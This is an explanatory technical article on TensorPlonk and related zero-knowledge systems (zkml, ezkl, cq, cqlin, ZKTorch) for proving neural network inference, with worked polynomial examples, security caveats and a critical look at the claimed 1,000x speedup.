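# TensorPlonk: zero-knowledge proofs of neural network inference

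## What TensorPlonk proves, and why earlier systems were slow

TensorPlonk is a system for proving that a particular neural network produced a particular output, without revealing the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Computer scientist Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed it in 2023. It belongs to zkML, the field of zero-knowledge proofs about machine learning. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it.

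The field grew out of the fact that many companies keep their models hidden and sell access through an interface, so users cannot tell which model answered them. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) lists the ways this can go wrong: the provider may be lazy and return random predictions, may be dishonest, or may have a bug in its serving code. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) adds that a better model may cost more to run, so a provider can gain by advertising one model and serving another. Kang's May 2023 blog post, *Verified Execution of GPT, Bert, CLIP, and more*, pointed to speculation that OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to cheaper models, which users had no way to check. Publishing the weights would help, but they are often trade secrets, and some providers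 trained them on private data.

### The statement

Kang and Edward Gan wrote down what the provider should prove in a post of April 2023, *Bridging the Gap*. Three values are public: a commitment C to the model, the input F and the output O. A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data, so that nobody can change the data later unnoticed. The weights w stay private. The provider, here the prover, shows the user, here the verifier, that it knows some w for which both of these hold:

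- w matches the commitment C;
- the model with weights w gives output O on input F.

The first condition means that every proof made against the same C refers to the same weights. Without it, the statement would be nearly worthless, because the provider could search for any weights that give O. The user still needs separate evidence that the weights are good and that they belong to the advertised model.

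These proofs are SNARKs, short proofs of a computation that a verifier can check without further exchange with the prover. Soundness means a prover with realistic computing power cannot make an acceptable proof of a false statement. The systems here aim for a stronger property, knowledge soundness, which requires the prover to actually have suitable weights. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing about the weights beyond what C, F and O already reveal. Succinctness means the proof is far smaller than the computation. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) reports proofs of roughly 6.5 to 29 kilobytes for eight models, the largest with 81 million weights.

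The proofs keep the network's weights secret, but not necessarily its architecture. Chen and colleagues require the provider to reveal the architecture, and South and colleagues concede that their proofs leak the general type of architecture.

### Fields, polynomials and KZG commitments

These proofs work on a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p. If p is 17, then 9 + 12 = 4, and dividing by 3 means multiplying by 6, because 3 × 6 = 18, which wraps around to 1. Real systems use much larger primes, and Kang and colleagues use one of 254 bits. The field has no decimals, so the prover first quantises the model, replacing its decimal numbers with scaled integers. In Kang and Gan's demonstration, which uses a scale factor of 512, a network that reads handwritten digits gives the integer 6614 for a score of about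 12.918.

A polynomial can encode a whole vector. For example, f(X) = X² + X + 1 encodes (1, 3, 7) because it has those values at X = 0, 1 and 2. This lets the verifier check whether two long vectors are equal with one random test instead of millions of separate comparisons. Two different polynomials of degree below d can agree at fewer than d points. If the verifier picks a random point in a 254-bit field and two polynomials agree there, they are almost certainly the same polynomial. For vectors of 2²⁸ entries, the chance that two different polynomials agree at that point is below one in 2²²⁵.

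The verifier must be able to make that test without seeing the polynomial. A KZG commitment, which Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg introduced in 2010, makes this possible by compressing the polynomial into one point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points or multiply one by a number, but no one can feasibly recover the number from the result. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) gives the formulas. Here, [a]₁ means the number a times a fixed public point.

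1. A one-time setup picks a secret number τ and publishes [1]₁, [τ]₁, [τ²]₁ and so on, up to the highest degree that anyone will need.
2. The prover combines these points, using the coefficients of f, into the commitment [f(τ)]₁. It never learns τ itself.
3. To show that f(x) = y, the prover divides f(X) − y by X − x. The division leaves no remainder exactly when the claim is true. The prover sends [q(τ)]₁, where q is the quotient.
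4. The verifier checks that q(τ) × (τ − x) = f(τ) − y.

In the example above, f(2) = 7, and f(X) − 7 = X² + X − 6 = (X − 2)(X + 3), so dividing by X − 2 gives the quotient X + 3. If the prover had claimed that f(2) = 8, there would have been no polynomial quotient.

Step 4 multiplies two numbers that the verifier cannot see. This is possible with a pairing, a function that takes a point hiding a and a point on a second curve hiding b, and gives a result that depends only on the product ab. The verifier computes one pairing for each side of the equation and compares them. The result lies in a third group where the verifier cannot apply the pairing again, so a pairing can check a single multiplication between hidden values but not a longer chain of multiplications. Designers of such proofs spend much of their effort on expressing large claims in that form.

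The system's security depends on keeping τ secret. Anyone who knew τ could take any commitment and any false value y, multiply the point [f(τ)]₁ − [y]₁ by 1/(τ − x), and obtain an opening proof that passes step 4. A model owner with τ could therefore "prove" an output that its committed model never gave, and the verifier could not detect this. The formal definition of zero knowledge in *ZKTorch* relies on the same fact, since it uses a simulator that holds τ and makes valid proofs without any weights. South and colleagues warn that leaking τ would remove privacy as well as security.

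The usual precaution is a ceremony in which many people each contribute randomness. As long as one of them destroys their share, nobody can reconstruct τ. Chen and colleagues use the result of a ceremony with over 75 participants, which works for every model and every proof up to 2²⁸ rows. A verifier who accepts these proofs trusts that at least one participant destroyed their share, which seems a mild assumption.

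### Writing a computation as a table

A commitment scheme by itself can only be used to prove facts about polynomials. To prove that a program ran correctly, general-purpose systems first turn the program into a circuit, a set of equations over the finite field. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes the prover's task as showing knowledge of a secret assignment of values, the witness, that satisfies all the equations.

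Plonk, a proof system that Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru published in 2019, led to a family of systems that arrange the circuit as a table. The software library halo2, from the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash, is the member of that family which matters most here. Each cell of the table holds a field element, and the circuit's designer can impose three sorts of constraint:

- **Gates** are polynomial equations that must hold within a row, for example a × b − c = 0. An extra column of zeros and ones switches the gate on or off for each row.
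- **Copy constraints** force two cells to be equal, so that the output of one step becomes the input of the next.
- **Lookups** force a group of cells to match some row of a fixed table.

The prover turns each column into a polynomial and commits to it. A gate holds on every row exactly when a certain combination of column polynomials is zero at every row's point, which is again equivalent to a division leaving no remainder. The verifier checks that division at a random point. A hash function generates the random choices from the prover's earlier messages, so the prover and verifier don't need to interact.

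Lookups handle the non-linear steps in a network, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A finite field has no natural notion of "negative", so a circuit with gates alone must break a number into bits to find its sign. Chen and colleagues count b + 2 cells for a b-bit number. A lookup needs two cells, one for the input and one for the output, plus a table with at least 2ᵇ rows. The table may not be worth building for a single ReLU, but it probably is for hundreds of thousands.

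### How zkml and ezkl compile a network

For real networks, software generates these tables. The zkml library, which Kang's group released in 2023, takes a model in a TensorFlow format and builds each layer from small predefined groups of constraints called gadgets. Since the same layer can take many forms, an optimiser simulates candidate tables, estimates how long each would take to prove on the prover's hardware, and picks the fastest. Chen and colleagues found that such design choices can change performance by a factor of 24. They also note the risk that the circuit is not equivalent to the original model. They do not formally prove that it is, and the zero-knowledge proofs do not remove this risk.

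The other widely used compiler, ezkl, starts from ONNX, an open file format for models. According to its documentation, ezkl converts the model into a circuit, generates a proof on a modified halo2, and lets anyone with the verification key check the proof. ONNX has over 100 operations, and *Honey I SNARKED the GPT*, co-written by ezkl's lead developer, explains that another library first reduces them to about 20. Most of the linear ones, including matrix multiplication, become repeated dot products (multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results).

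The two compilers lay out a dot product differently. For (2, 3, 1) and (4, 5, 6), the ezkl layout keeps a running total, with one constraint for each multiplication:

| x | y | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 23 |
| 1 | 6 | 29 |

The zkml gadget puts the whole dot product in one wider row (2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 6, 29) with a single longer equation. This uses fewer rows but more columns. Both layouts still give every input and every weight its own cell.

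### Why matrices are expensive

That last property makes large networks slow to prove. Multiplying a vector by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 4,096², or about 16.8 million, multiplications, and a direct circuit must account for each one. The ezkl layout needs about 16.8 million constraints to do this. In the zkml layout, each row of a 22-column table holds ten products and a running total, so the multiplication needs about 1.68 million rows. The number of rows must be a power of two, so the table grows to about 2.1 million rows.

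Gănescu and Morton report about 16 million constraints for an entire small language model with four layers and 250,000 weights. A single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs roughly the same number, and large language models contain many matrices of about this size.

Each cell also takes far more computation than the multiplication it records. An ordinary processor multiplies two small numbers in one step. The prover must place them in a column of field elements, convert the column between values and coefficients with a Fast Fourier Transform, and commit to it by adding up millions of multiples of curve points. Chen and colleagues identify the transform and the commitment as the operations that take the most computation. Memory use grows too, and South and colleagues found that the main limit on model size was the proving key, the file the prover works from. For a language model with 250,000 weights,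 it took up 219 gigabytes.

Freivalds' algorithm reduces the work of proving a matrix product B = WA. The prover computes B outside the circuit and uses the circuit only to check that Br = W(Ar) for a random vector r. For n × n matrices, this cuts the work from the order of n³ to n². The prover must commit to the matrices before learning r, or it could choose a wrong B that passes the check. zkml uses the algorithm, and ezkl has it too, since its Python reference lists a setting that disables it. The algorithm doesn't help when the input is a single vector, because multiplying W by one vector already takes on the order of n² work.

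Later authors describe the same obstacle. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) reports that putting large matrices directly into a Plonk-style circuit sharply raises proving and verification time. To avoid this, it cuts the matrices into blocks and merges the proofs. Chen, Tang and Kang call the general-circuit approach "highly inefficient" for today's large models.

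### From the 2022 paper to TensorPlonk

Kang's group had itself used the general-circuit approach. In October 2022 they published the first SNARK for a network at the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image recognition. Earlier systems had handled only small test sets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs). The group argued that an off-the-shelf system, halo2, was good enough if one translated the network into constraints carefully. They used a version of halo2 that needs no trusted setup. Their best model put the right label among its top five guesses 79% of the time. To commit to the weights, the circuit also had to compute a hash of them, which took about as much work as the inference.

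zkml was released on 3 April 2023. Kang reported that it could handle models with 92.4% accuracy on ImageNet, but not yet GPT-4 or the image generator Stable Diffusion.

TensorPlonk came later that year. *Mira*, a paper by Beal and Fisch on combining many proofs into one, credits it to Daniel Kang and Suppakit Waiwitlikhit, a co-author of the zkml paper. South and colleagues cite Kang alone. Both references lead to a blog post on Medium, so this description relies on later papers that cite TensorPlonk or build on the same components. According to Beal and Fisch, those components are KZG commitments and two protocols, cq for lookups and cqlin for multiplying a vector by a matrix fixed in advance. With cqlin, the prover's work on an n by n matrix grows with n and no longer with n².

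## How a proof is built, layer by layer

A typical layer multiplies a vector by a weight matrix and then applies a non-linear function, such as ReLU, to each entry. TensorPlonk proves the multiplication with cqlin and the non-linear function with cq. Beal and Fisch do not describe how TensorPlonk combines the two, so the procedure below is reconstructed from two later systems with the same components, their TensorStar and Kang's ZKTorch.

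1. The model owner quantises the model.
2. The owner preprocesses each weight matrix and each table of function values, and publishes a commitment to each.
3. For a given input, the owner runs the quantised model and commits to the vectors that pass between layers.
4. The owner proves each matrix product with cqlin and each non-linear function with cq.
5. The verifier checks these proofs against the published commitments, the input and the output.

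### Quantising the model

Beal and Fisch don't give TensorPlonk's quantisation scheme. The usual scheme, as Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, is to multiply each number by 2ˢ and round down. With s = 8, the scale factor is 256, so a weight of 0.7 becomes 179 and an input of 1.3 becomes 332. A weight of −0.7 becomes −180, which is p − 180 in the field.

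*Certified but Private* (2026) explains that multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scale factors. Here 179 × 332 = 59,428, which stands for 59,428/256², or about 0.907. To return to a scale of 256, the owner divides by 256 and rounds down to 232, which stands for about 0.906. The exact product is 0.91. All the terms in a dot product have the same scale, so the owner can add them first and round once.

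Rounding is awkward to prove because division in a finite field doesn't round. Xue and colleagues explain the standard solution, in which the prover divides v by B by supplying a quotient q and a remainder r with v = qB + r. The proof must also show that q and r are small, because wrong values can satisfy the equation too. For example, in the field with p = 17, dividing 9 by 4 should give 2 with remainder 1, but 6 with remainder 2 also satisfies the equation, since 4 × 6 + 2 = 26, which wraps around to 9. Requiring both q and r to lie between 0 and 3 leaves only the correct answer.

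Without these range checks, a dishonest prover can get the verifier to accept an output that the network never computed. Xue and colleagues point out that attackers have already exploited missing constraints in deployed zero-knowledge systems to forge transactions. The compilers ezkl and zkml seem to add too many constraints instead. In the circuits that Xue and colleagues tested, the rest of the circuit already implied an average of 25.5% of the constraints.

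The owner also has to choose the scale. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives a common rule for b-bit numbers, which sets the scale by the largest absolute value in the tensor and rounds every other value to the nearest step. One large value therefore makes the steps coarser for all the others. *NanoZK* (2026), which describes a proof system for language models, uses different formats for different operations. Its steps are about 0.00003 for normalised hidden states, which lie between −1 and 1, and about 0.0005 for softmax inputs, which need a range of −8 to 8.

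### Proving a matrix product with cqlin

In *cqlin* (Eagen and Gabizon, 2023), the prover and verifier start with KZG commitments to two polynomials, f and g, and an n by n matrix M that they fixed in advance. Each polynomial encodes a vector whose entries are the polynomial's values at the n-th roots of unity, the n field elements whose n-th power is 1. For n = 2, these are 1 and −1. The prover shows that multiplying f's vector by M gives g's vector.

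Beal and Fisch restate the protocol in full. As a small example, let M have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let the input be (5, 6). The correct product is (5 × 1 + 6 × 3, 5 × 2 + 6 × 4) = (23, 34).

1. **Encode the input.** The polynomial f(X) = (11 − X)/2 has the values 5 at X = 1 and 6 at X = −1.
2. **Spread it out.** Replacing X with Xⁿ gives A(X) = f(Xⁿ) = (11 − X²)/2.
3. **Encode the matrix.** The rows become R₁(X) = (3 − X)/2 and R₂(X) = (7 − X)/2. Let Lᵢ be the polynomial that is 1 at the i-th root and 0 at the others, so that L₁(X) = (1 + X)/2 and L₂(X) = (1 − X)/2. Then M(X) = L₁(Xⁿ)R₁(X) + L₂(Xⁿ)R₂(X) = (5 − X − 2X²)/2.
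4. **Multiply and divide.** Dividing A(X)M(X) by X^(n²) − 1, here X⁴ − 1, gives the quotient Q(X) = 1/2 and the remainder R(X) = (57 − 11X − 27X² + X³)/4.
5. **Read off the answer.** The part of the remainder below Xⁿ must equal g(X)/n. That part is (57 − 11X)/4, so g(X) = (57 − 11X)/2. Its values at 1 and −1 are 23 and 34.

The division works because Lᵢ(Xⁿ) × Lⱼ(Xⁿ) leaves no remainder when i and j differ, and leaves a remainder of Lᵢ(Xⁿ) when they are equal. Each input entry therefore multiplies only its own row of the matrix. For an input (a₁, …, aₙ), the remainder is the sum of aᵢLᵢ(Xⁿ)Rᵢ(X) over all i. Every Lᵢ(Xⁿ) has the constant term 1/n, and its other terms have degree n or higher. The part of the remainder with degree below n is therefore 1/n times the sum of aᵢRᵢ(X), which encodes the product.

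The verifier sees only commitments, so it checks these relations with pairings at the secret point τ from the trusted setup:

- A(τ)M(τ) = Q(τ)(τ^(n²) − 1) + R(τ), which confirms the division.
- R(τ) − g(τ)/n = τⁿS(τ) for some polynomial S, which confirms that the remainder and g(X)/n agree below Xⁿ.
- g(τ)τ^(n²−n) = P(τ), which confirms that g has degree below n. The setup publishes powers of τ on the first curve only up to n² − 1, so a prover with a longer g could not form the commitment to P. Without this check, the prover could add higher terms to g and so change the answer.

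The prover must also show that A is f(Xⁿ). The verifier picks a random γ, and the prover opens f at γⁿ and A at γ. The two values must be equal. With γ = 3 in the example, f(9) and A(3) are both 1. For a matrix of any size, the whole proof consists of seven curve points and one field element, and the verifier checks five pairing equations.

### Cached quotients, and what they cost

Dividing the polynomials directly would take the prover at least n² steps, because they have about n² coefficients. cqlin avoids this by doing most of the work in a preprocessing stage. A(X) is the sum of the terms aᵢLᵢ(Xⁿ), so Q(X) is the sum of the quotients of Lᵢ(Xⁿ)M(X), each multiplied by aᵢ. These quotients don't depend on the input, so they can be computed in advance. In the example they are −1/2 and 1/2, and 5 × (−1/2) + 6 × 1/2 gives the quotient 1/2 found above.

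The owner computes commitments to these n quotients once and stores them. For each new input, it multiplies the stored points by the input's entries and adds the results. It gets the commitments to R and S from stored points in the same way. This reduces the prover's work to O(n), so it grows in proportion to n. In the protocols that Eagen and Gabizon compare with cqlin, the work grows slightly faster than the number of non-zero matrix entries, which can be as high as n².

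For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the first round of the proof needs five commitments, each a sum of 4,096 terms. This takes about 20,000 multiplications of curve points, while a direct circuit has to commit to about 16.8 million weights. The owner must also do about 16.8 million ordinary multiplications to compute the product, but these are already part of running the model. If the input has several vectors, such as one for each word in a text, the owner repeats this work for each one.

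The preprocessing still grows with n². In Beal and Fisch's version, the setup contains about n² powers of τ on each of the two curves, and another n² points that encode the products Lᵢ(τⁿ)Lⱼ(τ). For n = 4,096, each of these three lists has about 16.8 million points. On BN254, the pair of curves that ZKTorch uses, a compressed point takes 32 bytes on the first curve and 64 on the second, so the lists take up about 2.1 gigabytes. Doubling n quadruples that. A setup with 2²⁸ powers, the size that the zkml paper uses, would cover matrices up to n = 16,384. The ceremony would also have to publish all the powers on the second curve, while an ordinary KZG check needs only one of them.

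The same lists work for every matrix of a given size, and the owner needs them only to prepare a matrix. Making a proof afterwards requires about 5n stored points. The verifier needs one point for each matrix, the commitment [M(τ)]₂ on the second curve, and doesn't need the lists or the stored quotients.

That point can also serve as the commitment to the weights, since the first pairing equation uses it directly. TensorPlonk's components suggest that it uses the matrix commitments this way. If so, it avoids the computationally heavy hash of the weights that the group's 2022 system needed.

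### Proving a non-linear function with cq

cq proves that every value in a hidden list appears in a known table. The notes *Lookup arguments* give the identity behind it. Suppose the table holds t₁, …, t_N, the list holds f₁, …, f_k, and the value tᵢ appears cᵢ times in the list. Then

1/(X + f₁) + … + 1/(X + f_k) = c₁/(X + t₁) + … + c_N/(X + t_N).

If some value in the list is missing from the table, no counts can make the two sides equal as functions of X. If the table is 0, 1, 2, 3 and the list is 1, 1, 3, the counts are 0, 2, 0, 1, and both sides equal 2/(X + 1) + 1/(X + 3).

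In Beal and Fisch's restatement, the prover first commits to the counts, and the verifier then picks a random number β to replace X. The prover commits to the fractions on each side and proves that they are correct. With β = 1, the fractions for the list are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, and those for the table are 0, 1, 0 and 1/4. Both sets add up to 5/4. The verifier can compare the sums without seeing the fractions, because a polynomial's values at the N-th roots of unity add up to N times its constant term.

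The order of these steps matters because a prover who knew β in advance could cheat. If β were known to be 1, for example, the prover could replace the 3 in the list with a 5, which is not in the table. That entry would then contribute 1/6 instead of 1/4. The prover could match this by claiming that the table entry 3 appears 2/3 times, since 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. Counts are field elements, so 2/3 is allowed. This attack almost certainly fails when β is chosen after the commitment.

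The table may be far longer than the list, but stored quotients again reduce the prover's work. A table entry with a count of zero contributes nothing, so the prover needs the stored quotients only for entries that appear in the list, which in the example are two of the four. In *cq* (Eagen, Fiore and Gabizon, 2022), preprocessing a table of N entries takes O(N log N) steps, and proving k lookups then takes O(k log k) steps, however long the table is.

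To prove a function such as ReLU, the table has to hold pairs of inputs and outputs. The verifier picks a random α and turns each pair (x, y) into the single number x + αy. With α = 10, a tiny ReLU table looks like this:

| x | ReLU(x) | x + 10 × ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 |

A prover who claimed that ReLU(−1) = 1 would have to find −1 + 10 = 9 in the last column, which doesn't contain it. The verifier picks α only after the prover has committed to its inputs and outputs, so the prover cannot search for a false pair that happens to match. KZG commitments can be added together, so the verifier builds the commitment to the last column from the commitments to the first two. The stored quotients combine in the same way, so the owner can preprocess the two columns once and reuse the results for every future α.

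A lookup table can rescale a value and apply the non-linear function in one step, which Chen and colleagues do in ZKTorch wherever they can. The table takes inputs at the scale 256² and returns outputs at the scale 256. To cover numbers from −8 to 8, it needs 16 × 65,536 rows, or about a million, and each extra bit of precision quadruples that number. In a halo2 circuit, the whole table has to fit in the circuit's rows, while with cq its length affects only the preprocessing. The lookup also acts as a range check, since an input outside the table has no matching row.

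### Joining the layers and verifying

The layers are linked because neighbouring proofs refer to the same commitment. If the layer in the matrix example also adds the bias (−30, −30) and applies ReLU, the product (23, 34) becomes (−7, 4) after the bias and (0, 4) after ReLU.

The cqlin proof ends with a commitment to (23, 34). The verifier adds the published commitment to the bias, which gives a commitment to (−7, 4) without any further proof. The bias must have the same scale as the product, so the owner stores it at a scale of 256² instead of 256. The cq proof takes the commitment to (−7, 4) as its input and a new commitment to (0, 4) as its output. The next layer's cqlin proof starts from the commitment to (0, 4). To swap in a different vector between two steps, a prover would have to open one commitment in two ways, which KZG makes infeasible.

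The verifier knows the network's public input and output, so it can commit to them itself and compare the results with the first and last commitments in the chain. It then recomputes every random challenge by hashing the prover's messages, and checks the equations. In Beal and Fisch's version, a layer with one matrix product and one lookup takes eleven pairing equations. The total number of equations grows with the network's depth but not its width, and both TensorStar and ZKTorch merge the layers' proofs to reduce it.

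Hiding the weights also requires randomness in the commitments. A plain KZG commitment has none, so someone who suspects that the owner is serving a particular public model can commit to that model's weights and compare the two commitments. ZKTorch prevents this by adding a random multiple of another curve point to each commitment. Beal and Fisch's restatements of cq and cqlin omit this random term, so anyone who builds a prover from them has to add it, along with similar protection for the values that the prover reveals at random points.

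### What the method cannot do

cqlin needs a matrix that the owner knows in advance. This covers ordinary weight matrices, and also convolutions, the sliding filters in image networks. Chen and colleagues split a convolution with a 3 by 3 filter into nine products with fixed matrices, and add up the results through their commitments at almost no cost. Retraining changes the matrices, so the owner has to repeat the preprocessing and publish new commitments.

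The attention layers of language models are harder to prove. They multiply two matrices computed from the input, so the owner can't store any quotients beforehand. ZKTorch uses a different protocol for these products. To check that C = AB, it picks random vectors u and w and tests whether uCw equals the dot product of uA and Bw. The prover has to go through every entry of A, B and C for each new input. None of the three TensorPlonk components that Beal and Fisch name would do this job, and together they are not enough for a full transformer.

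A second problem is that an honest prover cannot finish the proof if a value falls outside its table, because there is no row to point to, even though the model ran normally. The risk depends on how the owner chose the range. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* distinguishes static quantisation, which sets the scale from sample inputs, from dynamic quantisation, which uses the values in the current run. An unusual input can produce values outside a static range. The owner can clip large values to the edge of the range, but then the quantised model differs more from the original.

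Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, easily produces large numbers because it uses exponentials. For scores of 12 and 10, the exponentials are about 162,755 and 22,026. Chen and colleagues first subtract the largest score from every score, which changes the exponentials to 1 and about 0.135. The probabilities stay the same, at 88% and 12%, and the exponentials never exceed 1. The prover must also prove that it subtracted the true maximum.

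The cqlin equations hold for any field elements, so they don't prove that the committed weights are small scaled integers. A dishonest owner could commit to weights so large that their products wrap around the field and still land inside the table. These weights would satisfy every equation without matching any ordinary quantised network. A one-time range proof on the weights would rule this out, and anyone evaluating such a system should probably ask for one.

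Finally, the proof covers the quantised model, whose rounding can change the output, especially when two labels have nearly equal scores. Chen and colleagues measured this effect in ZKTorch, using 12-bit quantisation for the language model GPT-J and 10-bit for the others. The accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 fell from 76.456% to 76.038%, and the F1 score of the language model BERT fell from 90.874% to 90.104%. GPT-J scored slightly higher than its reference on a measure of summary quality. These averages suggest that quantisation does little harm overall, but they don't show how many individual answers changed, since gains on some inputs can cancel losses on others. A user who compares proved outputs with those of the original model can expect some mismatches even if the provider is honest.

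## How fast it is, and how to judge the claim

South and colleagues mention TensorPlonk only briefly, as unpublished optimisations, and cite its announcement under a title that ends "delivering 1,000x speedups". Neither they nor Beal and Fisch give the model, baseline or hardware behind that figure. The title also calls TensorPlonk a "GPU" (graphics processor) for zkML, in quotation marks, which seems to be an analogy. South and colleagues cite other work when they discuss proving on GPUs, and the later systems with the same components, TensorStar and ZKTorch, both ran on ordinary processors.

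Readers can't check the figure directly from these citations, but they can estimate how much work the components should save and look at how related systems performed.

### What a fair comparison fixes

A speedup depends on the baseline as much as on the new system. In the zkml paper, Chen and colleagues proved ResNet-18, a network that classifies small photographs, in 52.9 seconds. They list an estimated 31 hours for an earlier system, vCNN, which would make zkml about 2,100 times faster. But on the older network VGG-16, zkml took 584 seconds, about 6.6 times as long as the 88 seconds for zkCNN, another earlier system.

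A fair comparison should fix the following, or at least report them:

- The model. The number of weights is a poor guide to proving time. With ezkl, South and colleagues proved an image decoder with 1.07 million weights in 142 seconds, while the language model nanoGPT, with 250,000 weights, took 2,781 seconds. The smaller model does about four times as many operations.
- The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one proof covers. It can be one or several thousand.
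- The hardware. The largest zkml tests used 128 processor threads, and some newer provers use GPUs.
- Preprocessing. cq and cqlin move much of their work into this stage, so leaving it out flatters them if the owner makes few proofs. For VeriLoRA, a system that proves steps of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list 156 to 554 seconds for committing to the model and 122 to 249 seconds for proving each step.
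- Memory. A machine with several terabytes costs far more than one with 64 gigabytes, and a prover that runs out of memory has no time to compare.
- Proof size and verification time. These can trade off against proving time. When Chen and colleagues set zkml to minimise proof size for ResNet-18, the proof shrank from 15.7 to 6.1 kilobytes, but proving took 87.3 seconds instead of 52.9.

The measured speedup also depends on how well the baseline's circuit is laid out. When zkml had only one way to build each layer, its time for a small recommendation model rose from 34.4 to 859.5 seconds, so a new system could look 25 times faster only because the baseline had a poor layout. A single extra row can nearly double the proving time if it pushes a halo2 table up to the next power of two. Xue and colleagues found redundant constraints in ezkl and zkml circuits, which suggests that even these baselines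 could be improved.

### Why the gain depends on the shape of a layer

For an n by n matrix, a direct circuit commits to at least n² values, while cqlin's seven commitments have about n terms each. Counting one multiplication of a curve point for each term gives:

| n | Direct circuit (n²) | cqlin (7n) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,096 | 448 | 9 |
| 512 | 262,144 | 3,584 | 73 |
| 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 28,672 | 585 |

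The ratio is n/7, so it reaches 1,000 when n is 7,000. The real ratio could be higher, because the direct circuit also stores inputs and running totals and has to transform every column. A thousandfold gain is therefore plausible on one very wide layer, but not on a 64 by 64 matrix.

The speedup for a whole network is smaller than the speedup for its widest layer. Suppose that products with fixed matrices took 99% of the old proving time. Even if proving them now took no time, the remaining 1% would limit the overall speedup to 100-fold. A 1,000-fold speedup would require everything else, such as lookups and attention, to take no more than 0.1% of the old time. cq speeds up lookups, but not attention.

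How often the model uses each weight also matters. Chen and colleagues list the weights and operations of the models they proved with zkml, and seem to count each multiplication and each addition as one operation. Twitter's ranking model has 48.1 million weights and needs 96.2 million operations, so it uses each weight about once. This is the best case for cqlin, which can replace a large matrix with a short proof. MobileNet, an image classifier, has 3.5 million weights and needs 601.8 million operations. It uses each weight about 86 times because it slides small filters across the image. Its matrices are small, and the prover must handle a separate vector for each position in the image.

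### The systems it had to beat

The table below gives proving times for general-circuit compilers before cqlin. The first three rows come from the zkml paper, and the last from South and colleagues.

| System | Model | Weights | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkml | MNIST classifier | 8,100 | 2.45 s | 0.007 s | 6.6 KB |
| zkml | MobileNet (ImageNet) | 3.5 million | 1,225.5 s | 0.018 s | 17.7 KB |
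| zkml | Distilled GPT-2 | 81.3 million | 3,651.7 s | 18.7 s | 28.1 KB |
| ezkl | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB |

The tests ran on different machines. Chen and colleagues used 32 threads and 256 gigabytes of memory for MNIST, 64 threads and 512 gigabytes for MobileNet, and 128 threads and a terabyte for GPT-2. South and colleagues started on a 10-core processor with a terabyte of memory, which had to hold nanoGPT's 219-gigabyte proving key. They ran their final tests on similar hardware that was about 20% faster.

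A thousandfold speedup over zkml would cut proving time to about 1.2 seconds for MobileNet and under four seconds for GPT-2. The speedup would be much less significant if it was measured on a single wide layer or against a slower compiler.

### The nearest outside test

Beal and Fisch tested TensorStar on a 10-layer network that classifies MNIST digits, and varied the width of its hidden layers from 32 to 8,192. They gave each proof system 60 virtual CPUs and 240 gigabytes of memory. TensorStar worked at every width tested. ezkl ran out of memory at widths of 2,048 and above, and SP1, a general system that proves the execution of ordinary programs, ran out at 8,192.

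This fits the operation counts, because at a width of 2,048 each hidden matrix has about 4.2 million weights, and ezkl's circuit needs cells for all of them. Beal and Fisch claim faster proving and lower memory use only for widths of 512 and above, so at least one competitor presumably did as well or better on narrower networks. At a width of 256, TensorStar was 1.8 times faster and used 1.9 times less memory than Protostar, a more general system.

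The test is less informative about TensorPlonk's speed, because Beal and Fisch did not run TensorPlonk. They built TensorStar to use less memory, by adding a way to merge proofs and changing part of cqlin. TensorPlonk might have been faster than TensorStar, or it might have run out of memory sooner. It is also impossible to calculate a speedup over ezkl from a run that failed, and the paper shows most of the times only as points on a graph.

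The network is also an easy case for cqlin, since its layers are wide and fully connected, with no convolutions or attention. Recognising digits doesn't require such a large network. The MNIST classifier in the zkml paper has 8,100 weights and is 99.06% accurate.

### ZKTorch

Kang's group used cq and cqlin again in ZKTorch, which has 20 kinds of building block and can prove inference for image, speech and language models. A large model may need up to 100,000 blocks, each with its own proof, so ZKTorch folds many of these proofs together.

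Folding replaces two equations with one. Suppose one proof claims that 2 × 3 = 6 and another claims that 4 × 5 = 20, both of the form a × b = c.

1. The prover sends a correction term, 2 × 5 + 4 × 3 − 6 − 20 = −4.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 10. Both sides multiply the first claim's values by 10 and add the second's, which gives a = 24, b = 35 and c = 80. They also compute a multiplier, 10 + 1 = 11.
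3. The new claim is a × b = 11c + 10 × (−4). Both sides equal 840.

If the first claim had been 2 × 3 = 7, the correction term would have been −5 and the right-hand side 940, so the check would fail. ZKTorch hides these values inside curve points, and the verifier checks the final equation with pairings. The prover can keep folding until one equation of each type remains.

Beal and Fisch's method folds proofs one after another. Chen and colleagues changed it so that the prover can fold pairs in parallel, then fold the results in pairs, and so on. Folding 1,024 proofs this way takes ten rounds instead of 1,023 consecutive steps. The change cut the proving time for GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, from 8,663 to 1,398 seconds. For BERT, which is much smaller, the time fell only from 1,118 to 880 seconds.

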